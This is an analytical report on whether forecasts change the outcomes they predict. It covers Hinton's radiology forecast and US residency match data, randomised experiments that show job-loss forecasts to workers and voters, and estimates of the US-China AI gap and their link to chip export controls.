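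Results from other countries vary widely. Sit and colleagues cite a Canadian survey in which AI discouraged a sixth of the students interested in radiology, and a German one in which students did not expect AI to replace radiologists. In Spain, *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* found that 27 of 281 students would change their choice of specialty because of AI and another 95 might. In São Paulo, *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* found that only 26 students had ever considered radiology, and that 11 of them had dropped it because of AI.

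Fear of AI clearly reached students and changed what some of them said they wanted. How much of that fear came from Hinton is unknown. Sit and colleagues blame prominent computer scientists and investors for spreading the idea that radiologists would become obsolete, but students could also have been reacting to the technology itself. An experiment that showed the forecast to randomly chosen students could separate its effect from that of the technology, as experiments on retraining do for workers.

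### Training posts before and after 2016

Students' fears reduce the number of radiologists only if training posts stay empty. The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) assigns doctors to posts each March, based on how applicants and hospitals rank each other. The figures below come from its reports *Results and Data 2016 Main Residency Match* (2016) and *Results and Data 2026 Main Residency Match* (2026). They cover diagnostic radiology, excluding the few posts reserved for doctors who have already done other training.

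| Match | Posts offered | Posts left empty | Posts taken by final-year students at American MD schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,111 | 86 | 831 |
| 2013 | 1,126 | 63 | 825 |
| 2014 | 1,145 | 74 | 776 |
| 2015 | 1,132 | 150 | 646 |
| 2016 | 1,133 | 45 | 754 |
| 2026 | 1,239 | 25 | 825 |

Radiology had lost much of its appeal before Hinton made his forecast. The number of medical students entering it fell by 22 per cent between 2012 and 2015. The recovery began with the 2016 match, which was also too early for the forecast to have affected it, because doctors in that match had applied in 2015.

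Interest in radiology held up after the speech. The forum thread *trends in radiology applications over time* reproduces NRMP figures showing that 808 final-year students at American MD schools applied for radiology in 2016, 916 in 2017 and 1,005 in 2018. The number who preferred radiology to any other specialty hardly changed (734, 706 and 767), so most of the growth came from students who listed it as an alternative. *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates* (Futela, Malhotra and colleagues) found that competition for posts increased sharply between 2016 and 2018.

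Without the fear of AI, applications might have risen even faster, but most of the extra applicants would have found no post. Figures from the Association of Program Directors in Radiology (APDR) show that the matches from 2018 to 2025 filled all but 105 of more than 9,000 posts, and filled every post in 2023. As with AI chips, the smaller of demand and capacity determines the outcome. For the main type of post, which starts after a year of general training, there were 1,360 applicants for 982 posts in 2016 and 1,741 for 1,083 in 2026. A few posts can stay empty even when applicants outnumber them, because hospitals find some applicants unacceptable and others prefer another specialty.

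Hospitals, which train radiologists, were the other audience for Hinton's advice, and they ignored it. Besides the extra diagnostic posts, they expanded a new combined programme in interventional radiology, whose specialists use scans to guide procedures, from 14 posts in 2016 to 238 in 2026. Posts in the two fields combined grew by 29 per cent. Hospitals might have added more without the forecast, but the usual explanation for the limit is money. In *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change*, published by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), a programme director explains that significant growth depends on federal funding. RSNA also describes the number of training posts as relatively flat for 30 years, which is inconsistent with the growth since 2016.

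### How much of the shortage the forecast explains

The United States has a shortage of radiologists. In May 2026 there were 7,469 active job advertisements for them, and about a fifth had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before. Mousa cites a lower average of $520,000, which was 48 per cent above the 2015 figure without adjusting for inflation.

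Growing demand for scans is the most obvious cause. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiology caseloads rose 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, far more than the number of radiologists rose over the whole decade. The growth started long before 2018. Liu (2023) reports in *Changes in Radiology Due to Artificial Intelligence That Can Attract Medical Students* that CT scans rose 230 per cent and MRI scans 304 per cent over two decades in the United States and Canada. RSNA cites an older and sicker population and radiologists retiring early.

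Faster work can increase demand. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity on CT scans nearly doubled within a year. Hospitals elsewhere made the same change, and doctors ordered more scans because results came sooner. In the United States, scans per insured patient rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008. AI may be having a similar effect now. If so, radiologists would have stayed busy even if nobody had heard Hinton's forecast.

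The matches of 2018 to 2021, whose trainees could have qualified by 2026, left 80 posts empty. Even if Hinton's forecast caused all of those vacancies, they amount to less than one month's intake of trainees and about 1 per cent of the number of job advertisements in May 2026. The true effect is probably much smaller, because hospitals fill most leftover posts in a second round the same week, and some would have stayed empty anyway. The five matches up to 2016 left 418 posts empty, so the earlier loss of interest probably contributed more to the shortage than Hinton did.

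The forecast therefore explains perhaps 1 per cent of the American shortage, and possibly none of it. This estimate would be too low if fear of AI also led radiologists to retire early or officials to withhold money for training, but there is no evidence of either. According to a workforce census cited by Sit and colleagues, Britain already had an acute shortage by 2018, before students who heard Hinton could have qualified.

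Hinton advised cutting training by 100 per cent. Hospitals offered about 4,500 posts in the four matches from 2018 to 2021, so the 80 that went unfilled were a cut of less than 2 per cent. The slope of the response function for the number of new radiologists is therefore at most about 0.02.

The slope may be larger for newer forecasts. APDR's early figures for the 2026 match show 15.5 per cent fewer applicants to diagnostic radiology than at the 2023 peak, while applicants to all specialties fell by only about 2 per cent. *U.S. Radiology Training Programs Offer More Positions Than Ever* (2026), on RT Medical's company blog, also describes the pool as shrinking while training positions increase. Some of these students may be worried about AI, though they can read forecasts far more recent than Hinton's 2016 speech. If applicant numbers keep falling while hospitals add positions, more positions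 will go unfilled, and each unfilled position will mean one fewer radiologist in the early 2030s.

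## Experiments that show people job-loss forecasts

Medical students heard Hinton's forecast alongside other news about AI, so nobody can say how much of their fear the forecast caused. Researchers have studied the effects of job-loss forecasts more directly in randomised information experiments. The participants are mostly workers and voters, who might reduce the predicted losses by learning new skills or pressing governments to act.

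### Two well-known estimates

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that about 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation within a decade or two. They labelled some occupations by hand, asking whether computer-controlled equipment could do the tasks, and extrapolated to the rest (Golin and Rauh, 2022, *The Impact of Fear of Automation*).

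Later estimates were much lower. *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) cites an estimate of 9 per cent for the United States, from researchers who looked at the tasks in individual jobs. Frey and Osborne's method, by contrast, treats all bookkeepers alike, although some spend half the day on work that a computer can't do.

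The 47 per cent estimate described what machines might become able to do, and employers may keep people in jobs that machines could do. But many readers took it as a forecast of unemployment. In *The End of Work Is Near, Isn't It?*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) think such estimates fuelled a public debate that focuses on the jobs machines replace and neglects those they create. Thirteen years after the estimate, mass unemployment has not come, but that is little evidence against the estimate, because people whose work is automated can find other jobs.

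According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Dario Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. He hoped the warning would make governments and other AI companies prepare, so he wanted it to be at least partly self-defeating.

Amodei's position has since moved back and forth. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans", Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*. In May he stressed that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, people can concentrate on the remaining 10 per cent and get far more done. By June he was again emphasising the danger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he saw a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job losses despite everyone's efforts.

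Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the American labour market, and that he didn't expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. But he found that employers were hiring fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. His view is compatible with Amodei's forecast, which runs until 2030, though the earliest date in Amodei's range has passed without the predicted rise in unemployment.

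In September, Anthropic published scenarios for 2030. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that white-collar employment falls by about 4 per cent in one scenario and by more than 20 per cent in the most extreme, where unemployment reaches nearly 12 per cent. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* notes that the model leaves out government responses. The scenarios are therefore conditional forecasts of what would happen if governments did nothing new.

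### General warnings and reassurance

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people react more strongly to a job-loss forecast when its date is earlier. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults. A control group read no forecast, and three other groups read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The forecasts listed occupations from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

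Reading any of the forecasts made people somewhat more worried about unemployment caused by technology. But UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), which reproduces the study's abstract, reports that earlier dates generally didn't worry people more than later ones. Earlier dates also didn't increase support for a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang looked at each date separately, only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly, perhaps because people found it more credible.

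This experiment comes closest to measuring a slope, because the groups read similar texts with different dates. Bringing the forecast forward by 34 years had no clear effect on policy views. Participants also barely changed their own estimates of when jobs would disappear, so the forecast did little to change the beliefs through which it could affect outcomes. In early 2024, many of them may have found it absurd that AI would take nurses' jobs by 2026. People have since used much better AI systems, so a date five years ahead might convince more of them now.

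A political speech affects policy views more than a forecast date does. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Some read a fictional politician's statement that automation and AI would destroy jobs and that the government would protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or none. Among those who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

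Support for particular policies changed less clearly. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. Reading about the subject may have had this effect, whatever the statement predicted. But taxing robots was clearly more popular among people who read the pessimistic statement than among those who read the optimistic one.

Arntz and colleagues tried to reassure people instead. In early 2019 they surveyed 5,147 people, about 3,000 in the United States and the rest in Germany. More than half of those who received no information expected automation to raise unemployment, although fewer than 30 per cent feared for their own jobs. One group learned of a study of several countries that found industrial robots did not significantly reduce total employment. Learning this reduced fear of rising unemployment by about 0.15 standard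 deviations, a small change relative to the spread of people's answers. The effect was still present in a follow-up survey.

Less fear did not consistently lead people to want less government action. After reading about the study, people who had been optimistic about automation wanted less government action, while those who had been neutral wanted slightly more. The pessimists' fears fell most, but their policy views didn't change.

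### Figures for a worker's own occupation

In March and April 2022, Golin and Rauh asked 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54, all working or looking for work, how likely they were to lose their job to automation within ten years. The average answer was 35 per cent. Half of the participants then saw their own answer beside the average answer that people in their occupation had given to the same question two years earlier. The researchers told some of them that this average came from Oxford economists and others that it came from people in similar jobs, but the stated source made little difference.

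The effects came mostly from people who received bad news. People shown a figure at least 50 points higher than their own guess wanted the average income tax rate to be 4 percentage points higher and favoured a much larger basic income. They also put their chance of joining or staying in a union 9.3 points higher. Good news had little effect on views about taxes and benefits, though very good news reduced support for government training and income support.

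Neither good nor bad news significantly changed plans to retrain or switch occupation. In the control group, people who feared automation were much more likely to have such plans, but the experiment suggests that something other than fear explains much of this link. For example, people who already dislike their job might both expect to lose it and want to leave.

Lergetporer and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Germany. They surveyed 3,012 employed people in May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. They told the treatment group what share of the core tasks in their occupation computers or machines could already do. The figures came from the same institute as those shown to the German tax advisers. About two-thirds of participants had underestimated the share. The error was largest in the most automatable occupations, where the median guess was 30 per cent and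 the institute's median figure was 75 per cent.

| Outcome | Average without the information | Effect, all workers | Effect, highly automatable occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of further training within two years | 40.7% | +2.3 points | +4.6 points |
| Chance of retraining for another occupation within two years | 27.1% | +3.4 points | +5.2 points |
| Share of wages they would give up during training | 9.6% | +1.3 points | +2.6 points |

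Further training here meant a course of at least 120 hours, so these workers were considering a substantial commitment. But the occupations they would retrain for were no less automatable than those the control group named. They had learned how automatable their own occupation was but probably knew little about others. The information also had no effect on their policy views, such as whether training should be compulsory for people in occupations affected by structural change.

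### Why the results differ

The table compares the main results. Only two of the experiments gave people a figure for their own occupation.

| Experiment | What people read | Support for government action | Plans to train or retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | A date for AI that threatens jobs | No clear change | Not reported |
| Battiston and colleagues | A politician's statement | Up 6.7 points after the pessimistic one | Not reported |
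| Arntz and colleagues | Evidence that robots hadn't reduced total employment | Depended on earlier beliefs | Depended on earlier beliefs |
| Golin and Rauh | The chance of job loss in their occupation | Up after bad news | No clear change |
| Lergetporer and colleagues | The share of their occupation's tasks that machines can do | No clear change | Up 2.3 and 3.4 points |

Forecasts probably affect workers more when they are personal. A worker who reads that AI will take millions of jobs can assume they will be other people's, as most of those surveyed by Arntz and colleagues apparently did, but a figure for the worker's own occupation is harder to dismiss. That helps explain why Menon and Zhang found so little effect, but not why the two personal figures had such different effects.

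People's earlier beliefs explain some of the difference. Most of the German workers had underestimated the figure, so the information was usually bad news. The Americans guessed only about 2 points too low on average, and nearly half received good news, so averaging over all the Americans could hide an effect. But even very bad news did not make them more likely to retrain, so earlier beliefs can't be the whole explanation.

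The two figures may also lead people to different remedies. Someone who hears that machines can do 75 per cent of the tasks in an occupation may expect the job to change and think the other tasks are worth learning. Someone who hears of a 75 per cent chance of losing the job may see no point in training for it and look to the government or a union instead. This explanation fits both experiments, though neither tested it. Battiston and colleagues cite another experiment, by Anelli and colleagues, in which workers watched videos of language models doing the workers' own most frequent core task. The videos affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

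Differences between the countries seem less important. Battiston and colleagues got similar results in all three of their countries. Arntz and colleagues found that fear for one's own job was more strongly linked to willingness to train in the United States than in Germany, even though German workers can get subsidised training, which might make them readier to sign up.

The experiments also asked different questions. Lergetporer and colleagues asked about training policy, whereas Golin and Rauh found their clearest effects on views about taxes and benefits. Menon and Zhang asked about specific measures. Battiston and colleagues got their largest effect on policy views with a general question about whether politicians should intervene, which is easier to agree with than a particular tax.

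### Stated plans and actual behaviour

Nearly all of these results are answers to survey questions, and the few checks on behaviour suggest that people often don't act on their answers. Battiston and colleagues let participants choose a petition about AI and gave them a link to sign it on a public website. Almost 43 per cent said they meant to sign, but only about 3 per cent did. Lergetporer and colleagues offered information about training courses and how to pay for them. The workers who had just said they were more likely to train were no more likely than the control group to ask for this information.

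If plans to train shrank as much as plans to sign a petition did, the German increase of 2.3 points would fall to less than 0.2 points. This is only an illustration, because a 120-hour course takes far more effort than a signature but also offers a worker much more in return.

*Adapting to AI* (Chuan, 2026), a trial registered in April, will track what people do. The researchers plan to recruit about 3,000 undergraduates at a large American state university. Half will explore a chart that ranks occupations by exposure to generative AI and talk to a chatbot about it. The other half will see the same occupations grouped by first letter and talk to an ordinary careers chatbot. The researchers will then use records to follow the students' courses, degree subjects, graduation and later employment until 2036. The trial should be able to detect effects as small as 0.07 standard deviations.

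Even this trial will measure only the effect of additional information, because students in the control group have also heard that AI may take their jobs. If both groups choose the same subjects, warnings may have no influence, or they may have influenced everyone before the trial.

Enrolment in computer science is hard to interpret for a similar reason. It records real choices, but students who avoid the subject may be reacting to the weaker hiring of young people that McCrory describes, which they can see without reading any forecast. Interest rates, pay and the number of university places matter too. Students who chose another subject in autumn 2025 because of Amodei's warning would normally have graduated in 2029, so their choice can hardly affect the number of programmers before the last year of his forecast.

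Governments can act on a larger scale. Germany's "Work of Tomorrow" law of 2020 lets the Federal Employment Agency subsidise training courses of more than 120 hours, and sometimes pay the whole cost, depending on the company's size. The law is aimed at people whose jobs technology can replace or who are otherwise affected by structural change. A year later, the labour ministry estimated that Germany would lose 5.3 million jobs by 2040 and gain 3.6 million. The law shows that a government will spend money to prepare workers for job losses it expects, but not that any particular forecast persuaded it to do so.

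In the United States, much of the detailed planning comes from Anthropic, the company that issued the warning. In June 2026 it committed $200 million in connection with job displacement, though Fortune (2026) found few details of how it would spend the money. The company's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) says it is trying to prevent or minimise job losses. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes measures for different levels of unemployment, including training grants, rewards for firms that keep their workers and, at 10 per cent unemployment, more generous unemployment insurance. Voters' answers in surveys have so far put little pressure on politicians to adopt these proposals. Battiston and colleagues found that neither American nor European parties gave AI and automation much space in their programmes.

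### Effects on the predicted job losses

Training makes the predicted losses slightly less likely. Suppose a forecast says that 10 per cent of workers will lose their jobs, and that it increases plans to train or retrain by as much as the German figures did. If each extra plan came from a different person, was carried out and halved that person's risk, the loss would fall from 10 to about 9.7 per cent, giving a slope of about −0.03. The actual slope is probably closer to zero, because many plans come to nothing and some people would retrain for occupations that are just as exposed.

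Higher benefits and a basic income would make unemployment less harmful without preventing it. Funding them through income tax could encourage automation a little by making workers more expensive compared with machines. A tax on AI would discourage automation, but a small one would have little effect. Amodei suggested to Axios in 2025 that perhaps 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue from their models could go to the government. If an AI tool costs $1,000 a year and does work that would cost $20,000 in wages, a 3 per cent tax would add at most about $30 to its price.

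Payments to firms that keep their staff could delay layoffs for some years. Unions could too, though higher union wages also give employers more reason to automate. Slower AI deployment would have a larger effect. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* reports that Amodei thinks job risks could limit how fast AI spreads in the United States. If governments slowed deployment because of those risks, job-loss forecasts would become clearly self-defeating.

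Employers who believe the same forecasts may cause some of the job losses. A company trains beginners because it expects them to be useful for years, so it has less reason to hire one if it expects AI to do the work soon. When it published Amodei's warning in 2025, Axios already required its managers to explain why AI wouldn't be doing a job before it approved the position. The German tax advisers planned to buy more AI but didn't plan more dismissals, which is evidence against a large effect, although they were short of staff.

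For the next few years, the slope for total job losses is therefore probably within 0.05 of zero, and its sign is uncertain. Governments could make the slope strongly negative later. But they may wait until layoffs show up in the unemployment figures, and would then be reacting to the losses rather than to a forecast.

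## Estimates of the AI gap between the United States and China

The American government has acted several times on the belief that China could overtake the United States in AI, whereas governments have done little so far about forecasts of job losses. It also controls exports of the chips that Chinese developers want, so it can change the size of the gap between the two countries. Estimates of the gap published in 2026 range from three to eight months, partly because they compare different things.

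### How to measure a gap in months

Evaluators measure the gap in months by finding how much earlier an American model first reached the score of the best Chinese model. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has stayed between four and 14 months.

The US government has its own evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. It used a method that psychologists developed for school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. The chance that model i solves task j is:

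p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns the difference between them into a probability of success, which is 50 per cent when the two are equal. CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted ability into points, with each additional 400 points multiplying the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. The American model with the closest score to DeepSeek's was GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

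DeepSeek's own tests implied a gap of only two months. The choice of benchmarks explains most of the difference from CAISI's estimate. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model solved 97 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 92. But on a private test of translating programs between programming languages, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent, against 60 for Opus 4.6 and 78 for GPT-5.5. Developers can train on problems like those in public tests. CAISI has an interest in showing an American lead and DeepSeek in showing a small gap, but CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results.

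The same pattern appears in a comparison of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six months on public ones.

Most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed, so people often use the gap between open and closed models to measure the gap between the countries. The three-month figure comes from such a comparison. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model was 177 days behind the closed ones, so China leads the United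 States by about three months among open models. A closed Chinese model could be ahead of the open ones, which would make the gap between the countries smaller than 93 days.

The estimate also depends on the date of measurement. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. It has grown by a day each day since, because no better open model has appeared, and it will drop when one does. An average over several years, like Epoch AI's, smooths out these jumps but is slow to show a real change. For open models since January 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months.

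Some evaluators measure only skill at attacking computer systems, which matters most to security agencies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that two Chinese open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar gap in October for a newer Chinese model.

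| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own tests, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | about 2 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Open and closed models | about 3 months |

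All of these figures depend on when companies release their models. If an American company holds back a finished model for two months of safety tests, the measured gap shrinks even though neither country's ability has changed. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

### From a measured gap to a forecast

These estimates describe how far the best released Chinese models were behind US models on a certain date. They are not forecasts, so predicting the gap in 2028 also requires an assumption about how fast each country will progress.

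The simplest assumption is that a trend will continue, but this can be unreliable. In June 2026, Dborin fitted a line to the shrinking gap between open and closed models on one popular index (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*). The line reached zero around 3 December, but Raschka later measured a gap of 93 days for that date. They used different indices from the same testing company, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap clearly hadn't closed. Dborin didn't trust the line either, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months for the whole period.

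Forecasters who look at chips expect a larger gap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China, a ratio of about seven to one. They also report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the American total grew at that rate too, the United States reached China's present level roughly two years ago. Yet Chinese models are only months behind. Their developers may use chips more efficiently, rent computing power abroad, or train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). If officials stopped the renting and the distillation, the gap in models might grow towards the gap in chips.

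Officials often treat a measured gap as a forecast, even though a gap of eight months in the spring may change by the summer. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers "took comfort" in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. That comfort ended abruptly when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July.

### From estimates to export controls

The official American argument for chip controls began with a forecast by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In March 2021 the commission warned that China could surpass the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade if trends didn't change. It recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking and restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips.

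The government went further. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a speech that being a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Sullivan gave the speech at a conference held by a successor organisation to the commission, so the commission's ideas did reach officials. There is less evidence that they changed the decision. Officials also worried about China's military, and the previous administration had already cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips.

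The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 was a test of the US export controls. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind the best closed models, but a cheap Chinese model that could reason well surprised investors and politicians, and President Trump called it a wake-up call. Some argued from this gap that the controls had failed and might as well be dropped, while Dario Amodei argued from it that they now mattered more. R1 was weak evidence about how well stricter rules would work, because DeepSeek had trained the model underlying it on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and which the US government didn't ban until October 2023.

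Policy after R1 followed neither argument consistently. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, the best chip that Nvidia could still sell to China, and in July it agreed to allow them again. In December it approved sales of the more powerful H200. Trade negotiations and Nvidia's lobbying seem to explain these changes better than any new measurement of the gap, since there was no reason for the gap to reverse within three months.

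DeepSeek's R1 did lead the US government to measure the gap more. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and CAISI then tested DeepSeek's. The Commerce Department, which writes the export controls, now also produces official estimates of the gap through CAISI.

On paper, Kimi K3 was a bigger shock than R1. It was 95 days behind by Raschka's measure, and the newsletter Interconnects reported that only two American models beat it on a leading index. Moonshot also made it open-weight. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), officials debated a ban that summer and decided against it. CAISI's preliminary evaluation of the model's cyber skills used a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The evaluation supported the more reassuring view, reported by The Decoder, that Chinese models were improving but remained consistently behind.

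### The Nvidia scandal and the November rule

Four months later, on 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened controls again with a rule on remote access, meaning the use of chips in a data centre somewhere else. Chinese companies couldn't buy the best American chips but could rent them in countries such as Malaysia. Under the new rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Sellers also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies.

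The rule's timing had little to do with any estimate of the gap. In the week before the rule, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over ties to Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore-based company Megaspeed. American authorities suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies, and suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), lawmakers from both parties called for tougher limits after the resignation and pressed for at least four bills on chip exports.

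The rule's origin also suggests that the scandal caused the hurry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, said when it announced the rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. BIS justified the rule by saying that companies could get around existing restrictions, and cited no figure for how far China is behind the United States.

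But the House of Representatives had already passed a bill to cover remote access, which was introduced in 2025, well before the resignation. Lawmakers wanted to close this gap in the law because they already believed that the United States was in a contest with China that chips would decide. Without that belief, Megaspeed would have been a matter for prosecutors. The scandal therefore probably explains the timing of the rule, but its content came from a belief several years old. If Epoch AI's average had been 12 months instead of seven, the rule would most likely have appeared in the same week.

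The case also shows why controls widen the gap by less than officials intend. According to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the Commerce Department blocked sales of AI chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world in October 2023. Three weeks later, Megaspeed passed to a newly created Singaporean owner. Megaspeed had no customers and almost no money, but it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips, and its suppliers needed no licence. McGuire, who supports the controls, notes that no outsider has yet established how many of those chips Chinese companies used.

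### Which way the estimates push the gap

For the gap in months, the slope of R is negative if a forecast of a small gap makes the actual gap larger.

American export controls contribute a negative slope, because a smaller estimated gap leads to policy that widens the real one. When officials read that China is close behind, they restrict chip exports, and Chinese developers then train smaller models or wait longer for computing power. The slope is also negative when the estimated gap is large. When Trump approved sales of the H200, he pointed out that American customers were already moving to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which China still couldn't buy. That lead made the sale easier to defend, and the sale helps China catch up.

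American companies also use the forecast to ask for fewer rules. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted material. If companies get what they ask for and develop models faster as a result, the gap widens again. Fewer rules may also make an accident more likely, which is a separate outcome with its own slope.

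China's reaction works in the opposite direction, and more slowly. A Chinese company that can't rely on American chips has reason to buy from Huawei even if Huawei's chips are worse, and the extra revenue helps Huawei improve them. In 2025 the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20 after the United States had allowed its sale again. But American controls can have caused only part of China's push for self-reliance, because the state set up its first large investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the main controls.

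The table shows how these reactions might combine, with invented numbers.

| Reaction when the published gap shrinks | Contribution after two years | Contribution after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The United States tightens chip controls | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| American companies speed up under looser rules | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| China develops its own chips in response to the controls | +0.05 | +0.25 |
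| Net dependence | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| Gross dependence | 0.25 | 0.45 |

If forecasters lower the published gap from eight months to two, the actual gap is 0.9 months larger after two years but 0.3 months smaller after ten. A forecast can therefore be self-defeating at first and slightly self-fulfilling later. The third row depends on the first, because China has less reason to respond if the United States doesn't tighten its controls.

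Some arguments about chip sales don't fit this pattern because they concern the gap in chipmaking rather than in AI models. Officials who favoured selling the H20 said that Huawei was catching up in chips, and that American sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. They used Huawei's progress as a reason to loosen the controls. A forecast that China is close in AI models and one that it is close in chipmaking can therefore lead the same government to opposite policies.

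The net slope for the gap two years ahead is probably between −0.2 and zero for the consensus forecast, and it is close to zero for any single estimate. Officials have tightened and loosened controls mainly for reasons other than these estimates, and new controls take time to have an effect because Chinese companies keep the chips they already have. Gross dependence is probably larger, perhaps 0.2 or 0.3, because the reactions are substantial but partly cancel out.

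### Is the race a self-fulfilling fiction?

A forecast of a close race between the United States and China can be wrong about the gap and still lead them to race. Both governments may spend more, trust each other less and drop safety rules, even if the gap never changes. Critics of the race story are mainly concerned with these effects.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of talking about an AI race from the dangers of an actual race and of someone winning it. They argued that talk alone can do harm because it makes a cautious policy look like a way to lose and presents possible partners as enemies. It can also lead to an actual race if the other side hears it and starts to compete.

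Ó hÉigeartaigh's later paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), examines the claim that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence and that the winner will dominate the world. He finds little evidence that the Chinese government was pursuing superintelligence. Its plans emphasised using AI in factories, hospitals and public services. American companies benefited from the claim because it helped them argue against regulation and for public support. Texts such as *Situational Awareness* then spread it among officials. He worries that China will conclude from American behaviour that superintelligence is worth racing for.

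The strongest evidence against calling the race a fiction comes from Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder has said the company aims to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive announced the same aim in 2025. China's 2017 national plan set a goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Moonshot has twice come within about three months of the best American models in 2026, which would be difficult without a deliberate effort. These facts show that there is a commercial contest and an official wish to lead, but not that the Chinese state is in a hurry to build superintelligence, which is the narrower claim Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument addresses.

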